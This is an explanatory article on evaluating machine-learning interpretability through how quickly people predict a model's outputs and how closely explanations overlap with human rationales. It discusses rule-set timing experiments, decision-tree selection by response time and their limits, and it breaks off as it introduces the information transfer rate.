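# Measuring interpretability by how quickly people predict a model's output and how closely its explanations match human annotations

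## The two measures and the question they are meant to answer

In machine learning, interpretability is the degree to which people can understand how a model reaches its outputs. A model here is a program that has learned from examples to turn an input, such as a film review, into an output, such as the label "positive" or "negative". Many models compute that output from millions of learned numbers, and nobody can follow the calculation by reading them. Researchers have therefore devised explanations that people can look at to account for an output, such as rule sets, highlighted words and heatmaps. They then have to judge whether one explanation is better than another, and by how much.

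Two common measures of interpretability are response time and overlap scores. Response time is the number of seconds a person takes to answer after being shown a task, here predicting a model's label. The person is often a crowd worker, someone who does small paid tasks online. An overlap score measures how far the words or image regions in an explanation coincide with those that human annotators marked as the reason for the label. Both measures are cheap to collect, but their value depends on whether they track how well people understand the model.

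### Why interpretability needs a stand-in

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, define interpretability as the ability to explain or present something in terms that a human can understand. This definition doesn't specify what to measure, so two people can accept it and still disagree about whether ten weighted words are easier to understand than a diagram with ten branches. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought that much of the field was relying on "you'll know it when you see it". People can use that standard to recognize a reasonable-looking explanation, but not to rank a model that uses few input variables against one that bases its predictions on a few typical examples.

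An operational definition gets around this by specifying a procedure and treating its result as the quantity. However, the procedure usually measures something a little different from what the researcher cares about. Its result is a proxy, something easy to measure that stands in for something hard to measure, in this case understanding. A proxy's validity is the degree to which it measures what it is claimed to measure, and this has to be checked by experiment.

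Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, reviewed 312 papers from 2014 to 2020 that introduced an explanation method. One in three measured nothing and offered only anecdotal evidence, a few examples that looked convincing. One in five reported a user study.

### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim sort evaluations by who takes part and what they do. In an application-grounded evaluation, real users do their real task. For example, doctors diagnose patients with the help of an explanation, and the researchers count the errors. This is slow and expensive, but it tests the system on its intended task. The scheme is still in use. *XALIGN* (2026), which presents a visual tool for studying explanations, describes its test with domain experts as closest to an application-grounded evaluation.

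A human-grounded evaluation still uses human participants but simplifies the task so that lay people can do it. Doshi-Velez and Kim give three examples. Participants can choose the better of two explanations. They can say how an input would have to change for the model to give a different output. Or they can do forward simulation, in which they see an input and an explanation and predict the model's output, whether or not it is correct. A participant who gives the true label when the model would have got it wrong has failed the task.

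In functionally-grounded evaluation, the researcher computes a formal property of the explanation without involving people. Billa et al. (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, for example, count the nodes in a decision tree and the non-zero coefficients in a linear model, and treat smaller numbers as more interpretable. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this level of evaluation most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the property. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), an audit that involved working analysts, shows why this validation matters. It found that standard computed criteria had no positive association with how clear the analysts found an explanation or how confident they were, and that sparsity, the property of using few features, was associated with lower confidence.

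Response time is a human-grounded measure when crowd workers are timed predicting labels. It can be an application-grounded measure if the people being timed are professionals doing their own work. Speed also matters more in some jobs than in others. Doshi-Velez and Kim contrast a bedside decision in a hospital, where the user has to grasp the explanation quickly, with scientific work, where the user may be willing to spend hours on it. Saving two seconds is much more useful at the bedside.

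Overlap scores are harder to classify. People supply the annotations, but only once, in advance, and without seeing the explanations that researchers will later compare with those annotations. A computer can then score any number of explanations without further human involvement. That makes the scoring functionally-grounded, so the condition about prior validation applies.

### The explanations

A decision tree is a series of tests. The reader starts at the top, follows the branch for each answer, and finds a label at the end. A rule set also assigns labels, but it uses if-then statements, such as "if the review contains 'dull' and does not contain 'funny', then negative". Either can be the model itself or a simplified imitation of a more complicated model.

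A saliency map, usually displayed as a heatmap, scores each word or pixel by how much it contributed to the output. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, computed such maps for images by calculating how much the score for a class, such as "dog", would change if a given pixel changed slightly.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which needs no access to the model's internals. LIME makes many altered copies of an input, with random words deleted or patches of the image greyed out, and records the model's output for each. It then fits a simple weighted sum to those outputs, giving the most influence to the copies closest to the original, and uses the largest weights as the explanation.

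Grad-CAM (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) applies to convolutional networks, image models whose layers record where in a picture various patterns occur. It takes the pattern maps from the last convolutional layer, weights each by how strongly the class score responds to it, adds them up and keeps only the positive values. The result is a coarse heatmap, 14 by 14 cells in the networks the paper describes, which software then stretches over the image.

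Highlighting words is the simplest way to display an explanation for text. The highlighted words are often those with the highest scores in a saliency map or from LIME. In some models, one component selects the words first, and another computes the label from those words alone.

### Both measures on one film review

A model labels this invented review negative: "Lovely photography, but the plot is tedious, the acting wooden and the ending dull. We left early." An explanation method highlights the words "plot", "tedious" and "dull".

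To measure response times, a researcher shows crowd workers the review and asks them for the label. If a worker takes 7 seconds with the highlights and 9 seconds without them, the highlights have saved 2 seconds. But having already read a review affects how quickly a worker labels it again, so an experiment has to compare different workers or different reviews and average over many of them. It also has to record the answers, because workers can respond quickly by clicking at random. In *Quantifying Interpretability and Trust in Machine Learning Systems*, Schmidt and Biessmann (2019) timed crowd workers on film reviews and assumed that decisions that are both faster and more accurate indicate intuitive understanding. They built on earlier studies of how fast and how accurately people could apply a model's rules.

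Comparing people's predictions with and without an explanation does not require timing them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, defines the utility of an explanation as the probability that a person correctly predicts the model's output with it, minus the same probability without it.

An overlap score requires a human rationale, which is the set of words that an annotator marks as the reason for the label. Suppose an annotator marks "tedious", "wooden", "dull" and "early" in the review. The explanation and the rationale share two words, "tedious" and "dull", and together contain five distinct words.

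| Score | What it divides | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Intersection over union (IoU) | shared words by all words that either selects | 2/5 |
| Precision | shared words by words in the explanation | 2/3 |
| Recall | shared words by words in the human rationale | 2/4 = 1/2 |
| F1 | twice the product of precision and recall by their sum | 4/7 |

Precision falls when the explanation contains words that the annotator did not mark, here "plot". Recall falls when it omits words that the annotator marked, here "wooden" and "early". F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either is low.

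*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) made these scores standard for text by assembling seven datasets with human rationales. It computes IoU for stretches of text and counts a predicted stretch as a match only if its IoU with a human one exceeds 0.5. The 2/5 above would therefore not count as a match if each selection were a single stretch. For methods that score every word instead of selecting some, *ERASER* summarises precision and recall across all possible cut-offs. Heatmaps also need a cut-off to determine where the highlighted region ends. When Selvaraju and colleagues tested whether Grad-CAM could locate objects, they kept everything above 15 per cent of the map's maximum and drew a box around the largest connected piece.

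Annotators do not fully agree with one another, so a perfect score is not a sensible target. On film reviews, DeYoung and colleagues found that individual annotators reached an average F1 of about 0.80 against the majority vote. Annotators also often mark enough evidence to justify the label without marking all of it, so an explanation loses precision when it highlights a good reason that the annotator left unmarked. DeYoung and colleagues collected fuller annotations for some of the datasets to deal with this.

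### Plausibility and faithfulness

An overlap score usually measures plausibility, which is how reasonable an explanation looks to people. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation reflects what the model used to reach its output. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) pointed out in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that an explanation can have either property without the other. In the film review, "plot" looks like a poor reason for calling a film bad, but highlighting it would be faithful if the model had learned to treat the word as a sign of a negative review.

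Nobody can read faithfulness off directly, so it too has proxies. A common one deletes the highlighted words and records how far the model's confidence in its label drops. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on explanation methods, notes that these proxies rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions, and it calls their validation an open problem. (Why a plausible explanation can misdescribe the model is an argument that needs its own evidence.)

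### Understanding the task, the explanation or the model

A claim about "understanding" must also specify what is understood. *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2022) examined 32 papers that measured people's understanding and sorted the measures by what participants had to get right. Some participants had to find the true label, which requires understanding the task. Others had to predict the model's output, which requires understanding the model. Others had to spot the model's errors, which anyone who knows both the true label and the model's output can do by comparing the two.

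An explanation is separate from the model it describes. A person can understand a set of rules and apply them perfectly but still be wrong about the model if the rules only roughly imitate it.

Understanding the task and understanding the model lead to different predictions when the model errs. Suppose a sarcastic review praises a film as a "brilliant" cure for insomnia, and the model labels it positive because of that one word. A person who understands only the task would predict "negative", while one who understands the model would predict "positive". On most inputs the two predictions are the same, so an experiment can mistake one kind of understanding for the other. Schmidt and Biessmann's film-review model labelled about 87 per cent of test reviews correctly. A careful reader who labelled all of them correctly would therefore have matched about 87 per cent of the model's outputs without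 knowing anything about the model.

Response time has the same ambiguity. The worker who needed 7 seconds instead of 9 may have learned something about the model, or may have just found the relevant words sooner. Forward simulation tests understanding of the model more directly, provided that the inputs include cases where the model's output differs from the obvious answer. Even then, it captures only part of what people mean by understanding. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) treats predicting the model as a minimal requirement and one ability among several, and separates it from participants' ratings of their own understanding. Overlap scores compare an explanation with what annotators know about the task, so they don't test anyone's understanding of the model.

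Interpreting any experiment with these measures starts with establishing whether its participants had to understand the task, the explanation or the model. The paper's description does not always make this clear.

### Where the two measures stand in current classifications

*Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) is the most extensive recent catalogue of computed measures. (VXAI is their abbreviation for the evaluation of explainable AI.) Dembinsky and colleagues found 362 publications that proposed a measure or a variant of one, and merged the proposals into 41 groups. The largest group, with 119 publications, compares explanations with a known or supposed right answer. In 50 of these, the researchers built artificial data in which they controlled the reason for each label. Dembinsky and colleagues count a match with that reason as evidence of fidelity, their word for faithfulness.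 The other 69 used human annotations, some originally made for another purpose, such as boxes around objects in photographs. A match with those counts as evidence of plausibility.

Response time does not appear among the 41 groups. Dembinsky and colleagues restricted the catalogue to measures that need no participants and left out papers whose only evaluation was with people. The catalogue does contain an entry called "Execution Time", with 34 publications, but it refers to the time a computer takes to produce the explanation.

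## What slows people down when they follow a rule set

Timing people's predictions is easiest when the explanation determines the output, as a rule set does. Everyone who applies the rules correctly gets the same output, so researchers can mark each answer right or wrong and then study what slowed people down. With highlighted words, readers still have to judge what output the words imply together.

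### Comparing tables, trees and rules

*An Empirical Evaluation of the Comprehensibility of Decision Table, Tree and Rule...* (Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues, 2011) compared several ways of presenting a model, including the decision table, a grid that lists combinations of conditions and gives the label for each. Inexperienced users answered questions about credit scoring with the different formats, while the researchers recorded their accuracy, response time and confidence. Users did significantly better on all three measures with decision tables, and this ranking is easy to accept because speed and accuracy agree.

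In a decision set, another name for a rule set, each rule applies whenever its conditions hold. In a decision list, the rules form a chain of "if" and "else if", so a rule can apply only when no rule above it applies. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) studied decision sets in *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability* partly because an earlier user study had found people faster and more accurate with them than with lists. In the earlier study, 47 students on a data mining course at Stanford University each received either a decision set or a decision list learned from the same medical records. They answered ten true-or-false questions about whether a few facts about a patient were enough to be sure of a disease, and two questions that required a written description of the patients who have a given disease.

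| | Decision set | Decision list |
|---|---|---|
| True-or-false answers correct | 97% | 82% |
| Seconds per true-or-false answer | 28 | 36 |
| Written descriptions correct | 81% | 17% |
| Seconds per correct description | 113 | 397 |

These differences are large, but the models the two groups saw differed in more than format. Different algorithms produced them, and the list left out two rare blood cancers that the set covered. The list's rules also averaged 8.5 conditions, compared with 3.2 for the set's, counting the conditions a reader has to carry over from earlier rules. Someone designing a rule set could not tell from these results which property to change first.

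In *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018) made the same complaint about this type of comparison in general. They instead varied one property of a rule set at a time, using 600 crowd workers recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Most of the same team then ran a version with 900 workers and more tasks, which *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) reports in full.

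### Recipes and medicines for aliens

The workers read that a machine learning system had studied a group of aliens. In the recipe version, the rules described what each alien liked to eat in various settings. In the clinical version, they described which drugs suited each alien's symptoms. The two versions had the same logical structure and differed only in wording and in how high the stakes seemed.

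The researchers chose aliens because nobody knows what an alien eats, so workers couldn't get the answers right from general knowledge, as a careful reader of film reviews often can. Each question involved a new alien so that workers would not carry over a preference from the last one. An on-screen dictionary defined the categories (bagels, rice and pasta are grains, for example), and the invented antibiotics all had names beginning with A.

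Lage and colleagues print this small rule set, slightly reworded here:

- If calm, or both nodding and sunny, then spices, or both vegetables and grains.
- If both rainy and grumpy, or calm, then dairy or vegetables.

Suppose an alien is nodding and grumpy, and the weather is sunny. The first rule applies because "nodding" and "sunny" both hold. The second does not, because it is not raining and the alien is not calm. The larger experiment used three tasks, which for this alien would look like this:

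| Task | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | What food would satisfy the alien? | Spices, or vegetables with grains |
| Verification | Would cinnamon satisfy it? | Yes, cinnamon is a spice |
| Counterfactual | Would that change if "sunny" became "rainy"? | Yes, the second rule would apply and it excludes spices |

The real questions were harder because workers needed all three observations to answer and most of the rule sets were longer. Narayanan and colleagues had used only the verification task.

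Simulation here is forward simulation, but the researchers wrote every rule set by hand, and none came from a trained model. The longer report calls the rule sets explanations, while the conference paper calls them models. A worker who applies a rule set correctly has predicted the model's output if the rule set is the model, but has shown only an understanding of the explanation if the rule set imitates a neural network. The response times are identical in both cases, so they can't be used to tell which of the two a worker has understood.

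### From 900 workers to 367

Before the main questions, workers completed a tutorial and three practice questions, one for each task. Those who made a mistake got a second set of three. Lage and colleagues excluded from the analysis anyone who didn't get a full set right, as well as six people who spent more than five minutes on a single question, presumably because they were distracted. This left 367 of the 900 workers, with 52 to 70 in each of the six experiments. The 2018 experiments, which had only one task, kept 452 of 600.

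Exclusion rules are normal in crowd work, but the effect of this one depends on who failed the practice questions. The longer report says the rule filtered out people who were rushing to get paid. If so, the exclusions mostly removed noise. The conference paper adds that the tasks were probably hard for lay people, because the researchers had designed them for expert users, and that some of those excluded might have learned with more training. In that case, the remaining workers were already good at handling logical statements, and their times are little guide to how the other 59 per cent would have done. Both explanations probably applied to some workers, and the practice questions couldn't distinguish those who were rushing from those who needed more training.

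### The cost of complexity in seconds

The researchers varied the size of the rule set, the number of defined concepts and the amount of repetition. A rule set had 2, 5 or 10 lines, and its output clauses, which name the foods or drugs, had 2 or 5 terms. The researchers call the defined concepts cognitive chunks. For instance, a rule set could define "windy" as "checking the news or coughing" and then use "windy" as a condition in later rules. Repetition was the number of times the conditions observed in the alien appeared across the rules.

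The researchers subtracted each worker's average response time so that slow readers would not distort the comparison, then fitted a linear regression. Each coefficient estimates how many seconds one more unit of a property adds when the other factors in that experiment stay the same.

| Change to the rule set | Clinical (seconds) | Recipe (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| One more defined concept | +6.0 | +5.9 |
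| Concepts written out instead of named | −13.0 | −7.9 |
| One more term in the output clauses | +2.4 | +1.6 |
| One more line | +1.2 | +1.0 |
| One more repetition of the observed conditions | +1.9 | +0.9 |

Because they ran many tests, Lage and colleagues applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual significance threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests. With the 66 tests in their tables, the threshold is a little under 0.0008. At that threshold, both results for concepts are significant in both versions, the results for lines and output terms are significant in only one, and those for repetition are not significant in either. The text of both papers gives the recipe version as the one where lines and output terms are significant, but the printed p-values indicate the clinical version (for lines, 0.00001 in the clinical version and 0.003 in the recipe version).

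Seconds per line and seconds per concept are hard to compare because lines and concepts are different kinds of unit. Over the ranges tested, going from one concept to five added more than 20 seconds, and going from two lines to ten added about 9. Part of this gap exists because workers had to use every concept to reach the answer but could skip over extra lines. The researchers designed the concept questions this way so that people couldn't just skim for the relevant concept.

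The size of the effects also differed between the two rounds. In 2018, Narayanan and colleagues found that each extra line added 3.3 to 3.8 seconds, about three times the later figure, and that repetition slowed people significantly in the recipe version. In both rounds, each extra concept added more time than each extra line. The later figure of one second per line applies to one set of questions and shouldn't be carried over to another.

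Lage and colleagues draw a practical conclusion. Algorithms that learn rule sets often include a penalty for complexity, which trades a little accuracy for rules that people can follow. Some earlier algorithms penalised overlap between rules, which is closely related to repetition. On these results, the effort would be better spent on length and on how the rules introduce new concepts. (Some of the same researchers have also used response times themselves to choose among models.)

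### Why a named concept took longer

The researchers had expected that naming concepts would help, because readers would not have to work through a long clause each time it appeared. Psychologists have long known that people remember more when they can group items into meaningful units. For example, the letters CIAFBINSA are hard to recall until people notice CIA, FBI and NSA in them.

Workers answered 8 to 13 seconds faster when the rules spelled out "checking the news or coughing" instead of using the name "windy" for it, compared with 12 to 15 seconds faster in 2018. In the clinical version, the difference was larger both times than the average time added by two extra concepts.

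Lage and colleagues suggest two reasons why definitions can slow people down. A definition adds a line, which may make the whole rule set harder to scan. People may also prefer to find an answer in one long line rather than read one short line to learn that coughing means windy and another to learn what windy implies.

The experiments also gave people little chance to benefit from named concepts. Each concept appeared only twice after its definition, and the next question brought a new alien with new rules, so nobody had a reason to memorise it. The names were arbitrary, as coughing has nothing to do with wind. Lage and colleagues cite earlier work by Schmid and others in which intermediate concepts that people could recognise sometimes made simulation faster. A doctor who sees "high cardiac risk" in every rule for a year has more reason to learn the concept than a worker who sees "windy"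 for half a minute. The alien experiments therefore don't show that models should avoid named concepts, and Lage and colleagues ask for follow-up studies with more familiar concepts and more frequent use.

### Speed bought with errors

In most tasks, people can answer faster if they accept more mistakes, which psychologists call the speed-accuracy trade-off. Someone who takes 20 seconds per question and gets 95 per cent right might take 15 seconds and get 80 per cent right when told to hurry, even though the rules are no easier to follow. Response times are therefore hard to interpret without also knowing how accurate the answers were.

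In the pilot studies, accuracy fell sharply when the researchers asked for quick answers or set a time limit, because people guessed as the time ran out. In the main experiments, the researchers told workers to put accuracy first and speed second. They also analysed response times for correct answers only, so fast wrong guesses did not lower the averages.

With those instructions, none of the changes to the rule sets had a significant effect on accuracy in the 2019 study. Lage and colleagues believe the instructions led people to keep working on harder rule sets until they were sure, so the difficulty affected response time instead. Narayanan and colleagues had seen this as an advantage, because response times can be compared when accuracy is roughly constant.

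It is less certain that accuracy stayed constant. The significance threshold was strict, and missing it doesn't show that there was no effect. In the 2019 regressions, going from two output terms to five lowered the estimated odds of a correct answer by about 30 per cent in both versions. In the clinical version of 2018, accuracy fell slightly as rule sets grew longer and rose slightly as they gained more concepts, and both effects were significant. Narayanan and colleagues raise the possibility that some kinds of complexity make people think more slowly and carefully. If so, some of the extra time people spent on new concepts may have improved their answers, and researchers shouldn't count all of it as lost interpretability. The 2019 experiments didn't reproduce the gain in accuracy, so this remains only a possibility.

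Restricting the analysis to correct answers can make a difficult rule set look easier than it is. If weaker workers get the questions wrong, the average time comes mainly from stronger workers. This matters most where people make many errors, as they did on the counterfactual questions.

Workers in the larger study had a financial reason to hurry, even though they were instructed to be careful. Each received $3 however long the work took. The conference paper gives the average as 19.42 minutes, which comes to about $9.30 an hour, and someone who finished in 15 minutes would have earned $12 an hour. Workers also rated how hard each rule set was to use, and their ratings largely followed the response times. The flat payment weakens these ratings as independent support for response time. Lage and colleagues point out that the ratings may have followed the times because slow questions lowered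 the workers' hourly pay.

### Reasoning or searching

The response times may mostly have measured how long people took to find things in the text. Adding lines gives people more to scan, and defining a concept in one place and using it in another makes them look back and forth, but neither necessarily makes the logic harder to understand.

The accuracy figures for the three tasks fit this reading fairly well. In the experiments on size, counterfactual questions took 14 to 21 seconds longer than simulation, and the odds of a correct answer were only about a fifth to a quarter as high. So despite the instructions, accuracy fell when workers had to reason through a change, though it barely changed when they had more rules to look through. The instructions alone do not explain that difference, although a larger sample might also have revealed effects of complexity on accuracy.

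Piltaver and colleagues (2016) found a parallel in decision trees. In *What Makes Classification Trees Comprehensible?*, they report that the most important factor was how deep in the tree people had to look to answer a question. That depth depends on the question as well as the tree, so the same model can appear easy or hard depending on which cases the researcher asks about.

In pilot studies for the alien experiments, Lage and colleagues varied the position of the boxes on the screen, the colours, whether the text appeared as rules or paragraphs, and whether conclusions came before or after their conditions. All of these affected both response time and accuracy. The team chose the layout with the highest accuracy and user satisfaction and kept it fixed, which makes comparisons within the study fair. But the response times still depend on the layout as well as the rules.

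People also don't necessarily find the rules they read fastest the most convincing. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-Based Models* (2018) drew on about 3,000 judgements from crowd workers and found no strong preference for simple rules. In some domains people slightly preferred longer rules, although the alien experiments suggest they would read those more slowly.

Searching still slows down anyone who has to use a rule set, and a bedside decision may well depend on that time. But if named concepts are slow only because readers have to hunt for their definitions, better highlighting would fix the problem without changing the model. Lage and colleagues suggest marking where the observed conditions occur in the rules, to see whether named concepts then stop slowing readers down.

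## Choosing among models by response time

In *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*, Lage, Ross and colleagues (2018) timed people on candidate models and searched for the one whose labels people could predict fastest. A less direct approach is to penalise the properties that slowed people down in the alien experiments, but the resulting model might still be hard to follow.

Their reason was that penalising size only helps if people find smaller models easier. They pointed to a case in medicine where doctors preferred longer decision trees to shorter ones.

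### The score and the prior

For a single input, the human-interpretability score of a model is

score = maximum time − mean response time,

or zero if the mean response time is above the maximum. The mean response time is how long people take, on average, to predict the label that the model assigns to that input. The maximum is a cap, which the researchers set high enough to keep all genuine answers and exclude outliers. Suppose the cap is 60 seconds. A tree that people simulate in 20 seconds scores 40, one that takes them 35 seconds scores 25, and one that takes them 70 seconds scores 0. Averaging over a sample of inputs gives the score for the whole model.

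Lage and colleagues use this average as a prior. In Bayesian statistics, a prior expresses how strongly someone favours each model before looking at the data, and a likelihood expresses how well each model fits the data. The best model has the highest product of the two. Many common penalties for complexity, such as a penalty on the number of non-zero weights, amount to priors. A computer can calculate those priors from a formula, but this one requires a user study for every model.

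In this case, the likelihood takes its highest value for every model above a chosen accuracy threshold. Only the prior distinguishes these models, so the method selects the one that people simulate fastest. A reviewer for NeurIPS, which published the paper in 2018, suggested stating this rule directly and leaving out the probabilities.

Accuracy above the threshold therefore has no effect on which model is chosen. One dataset describes edible and poisonous mushrooms. Decision trees could label all the validation examples correctly, but the researchers set the threshold at 95 per cent to have a variety of trees to choose from. A tree that mislabels one mushroom in twenty can be chosen over a perfect one if people read it a little faster, although anyone deciding which mushrooms to eat would need the accuracy more than the speed.

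### The search

The procedure checks a model's accuracy first because a computer can do this quickly. Lage and colleagues trained 500 decision trees on each of three datasets: the mushrooms, census records labelled by whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and an artificial dataset. They randomly varied settings such as the maximum depth and rejected trees whose accuracy was below the threshold.

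They then timed people on one tree and used a Gaussian process to estimate the times for the others. A Gaussian process is a statistical method that predicts unknown values from nearby known ones and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. Here, two trees are nearby if they rely on the same features to a similar degree.

The procedure next tests the tree with the lowest predicted time after subtracting the uncertainty. For example, a tree predicted to take 20 seconds with an uncertainty of 2 scores 18, and a tree predicted to take 24 seconds with an uncertainty of 9 scores 15. The procedure picks the second tree because it might turn out to be faster, despite its longer predicted time. People take a quiz on that tree, the Gaussian process updates its estimates, and the cycle repeats for ten iterations.

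The search depends on similar models having similar response times. One NeurIPS reviewer doubted that the similarity measure captured this. Adding many tiny weights to a linear model barely changes how much the model relies on each feature, but gives the reader much more to work through. The Gaussian process would still treat the short and long versions as near neighbours.

### Neural networks and what people read instead

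Some participants in the user study in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019) needed more than 30 minutes to work through a neural network's calculations. Lage and colleagues therefore borrowed LIME's idea and gave each input its own small decision tree. They tried this on 250 networks that predict the type of forest covering a piece of land.

To build a local tree, the procedure generates 10,000 artificial inputs close to the original and records whether the network gives each one the same label as the original. It then fits the simplest tree that reproduces at least 90 per cent of those results. The score depends on how long a person would take to use that tree.

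Response time therefore measures how easily people can use the explanation, which may disagree with the network on up to a tenth of nearby inputs. Two of the reviewers found this part unconvincing, and one noted that a model can be easy to explain locally but hard to understand as a whole.

If the network gives almost all the inputs near a given input the same label, there is no boundary for a tree to describe. The procedure then builds no tree and assigns the full score, as if people had answered in zero seconds. A network with fewer inputs near a boundary can therefore score better even if nobody finds it easier to understand. Lage and colleagues used the networks only in simulations, so they did not test with people whether this matters.

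### Size measures that disagree

The simulations used four measures of a tree's size in place of human response times:

- the average length of the path from the top of the tree to a label
- the average number of different features along that path
- the number of nodes in the whole tree
- the number of features used anywhere in the tree

For each pair of measures, Lage and colleagues took the best model by one and checked its rank by the other. It sometimes ranked far down the list, so the measures are not interchangeable. A researcher who chooses the model with the fewest nodes could therefore miss the best model for readers who mainly care about path length.

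Lage and colleagues also calculated the correct measure from a small sample of inputs, since people can answer only a few questions. This often ranked the best model higher than an exact calculation of the wrong measure did, although the neural networks needed larger samples. They take this as a reason to prefer a few noisy human measurements to a precise substitute. But the only noise in this simulation came from the choice of inputs. Real response times also vary from person to person, and that variation turned out to be the larger problem.

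Across 100 simulated runs for each measure, testing ten models in the order chosen by the Gaussian process found better models than testing ten at random.

### The abandoned crowd pilot

Lage and colleagues had hoped to run the search on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each new tree depends on the results for the previous ones, and it would have been hard to bring back the same workers for every round, so different workers had to judge different trees. In a pilot, they paid workers $2 each to answer 16 questions about one of two trees. They excluded people who failed the practice questions or took less than 5 seconds or more than 5 minutes on any question.

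| Average path length of the tree | Workers | Mean response time (seconds) | Standard error | Median (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 33 | 31.6 | 3.0 | 26.9 |
| High | 24 | 30.9 | 2.3 | 30.3 |

Workers' mean response time was slightly lower with the longer paths, but their median was higher. The means differed by 0.7 seconds, with a standard error of nearly 4 seconds, so the pilot couldn't show which tree was easier. The standard errors imply that individual workers' averages typically differed from the mean by more than 10 seconds. Each worker saw only one tree, so the researchers couldn't correct for slow readers, as they did in the alien experiments, or tell whether slow responses were due to the worker or the tree.

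Halving the error would have required four times as many workers, and a full run would have cost around $1,000 even at the pilot's sample sizes. Lage and colleagues replaced the crowd workers with machine learning graduate students and postdocs, who stayed for the whole search.

### Two runs with machine learning researchers

Seven people took part in the census run and nine in the mushroom run. They answered eight questions about each tree. The screen showed a drawing of the tree and the values of its features, and they had to pick the label the tree would give.

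Average response times fell on both datasets as the search went on. The search did not use the four size measures, but it still ended at small trees. The final mushroom tree had the fewest nodes and the shortest paths, and the final census tree had the fewest features. Lage and colleagues conclude that different kinds of simplicity matter for different datasets. That would explain why no single size measure works everywhere, but the evidence comes from one run per dataset, and with so few participants none of the differences were statistically significant.

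Practice could also have lowered the times, because the same people took every quiz and the trees that the search predicted would be fast came later. To check this, the researchers had one person take the same quiz ten times. That person's average time fell by about 2 seconds, which the researchers considered small compared with the drop in the main runs. The check is reasonable, but results from one person are weak evidence that the trees, rather than practice, caused the improvement.

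At the end of each run, participants took quizzes on two trees that were best by the size measures. Their times were about the same as on the trees the search had found, though the comparison was slightly biased against the search because participants had had the most practice by then. One of the NeurIPS reviewers saw the similar times as the paper's main weakness, since a computer can find the smallest tree without timing anybody. The reviewer added that if the aim was to learn which size measures matter, it would be easier to vary them deliberately and time people on the results, as in the alien experiments with rule sets.

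### How quick wrong answers could win

The same reviewer asked whether the score took correctness into account. The published formula contains only time, so it is exposed to the speed-accuracy trade-off. Two invented trees show what could happen with a cap of 60 seconds:

| | Mean response time | Correct answers | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree A | 20 seconds | 95% | 40 |
| Tree B | 12 seconds | 60% | 48 |

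Tree B has the higher score, although people using it do little better than chance. A tree so confusing that everyone clicked at random after 3 seconds would score even higher, at 57. Timing only the correct answers would still reward random clicking, because with two possible labels about half of the random clicks are correct. Multiplying each score by the share of correct answers would put Tree A ahead, 38 to about 29.

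Nothing this extreme happened in the human runs, where accuracy stayed above 85 per cent. But an accuracy difference of 86 versus 100 per cent could still change which model is chosen when response times are close. The risk would be greater with crowd workers paid a flat fee.

### Later work

Researchers have since reused parts of this method, but as of late 2026 nobody seems to have published another search that selects models by how quickly people predict their labels. Several teams asked people for judgements instead. In *Learning Interpretable Concept-Based Models with Human Feedback*, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2020) have the user accept or reject proposed links between features and concepts, such as a link between a code for generalised anxiety and the concept "anxiety". They tested the method with simulated users. *Segmentation, Classification and Interpretation of Breast Cancer Medical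 Images* (2024), like the original method, starts by finding the most accurate models, but then has a pathologist score their explanations.

Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*, came closer to the original design. They collected 334 responses to a survey about mathematical formulas, in which some questions asked for a formula's output. They scored each kind of formula by multiplying the share of correct answers by people's confidence, and did not include response time. They then fitted an equation that predicts this score from properties such as length and the number of nested operations like sines, and used it to guide an automatic search for formulas. This method needs people only once, but the search again relies on a computed proxy, although one learned from human answers.

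In a follow-up study, *Model Learning with Personalized Interpretability Estimation (ML-PIE)* (Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues, 2021), 61 engineering students clicked on the more interpretable of two formulas while the search was running. The students modestly preferred the resulting formulas to those found by minimising length when the formulas were complicated, but minimising length did just as well for simpler ones.

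Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) measured computer time instead of human time in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*. They took policies, which are models that choose actions in a game or control task, rewrote each one as a plain sequence of steps, and timed a computer running it. By this measure decision trees were more interpretable than neural networks, but by program size a network could rank as more interpretable than a tree. The disagreement that Lage and colleagues found among size measures reappears here, and it can't be settled without human timings.

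Researchers still measure people's response times when evaluating finished models. In *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025), 30 participants predicted the moves of a decision tree playing Ms. Pac-Man. The researchers recorded both speed and accuracy, which avoids the gap in the 2018 score, but they tested only one tree and did not use the results to choose it.

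Researchers have also used human response times in training, for a different purpose. When people choose between two answers from a language model, developers can use those choices to train a reward model that predicts which answers people like. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) and *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) describe ways to add the time each choice took. *ResponseRank* (2025) explains that people tend to decide faster when they strongly prefer one option, so the time helps estimate how strong that preference is. A fast choice in this setting is evidence about the person's preferences, not about whether the person understands a model.

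## Speed and agreement combined in an information transfer rate

A score that counts only time rewards quick guessing. Schmidt and Biessmann proposed a measure that also takes account of what people answer. They divide the information that people's labels carry about the model's labels by the average response time, and call the result the information transfer rate. Their argument for it rests on three propositions:

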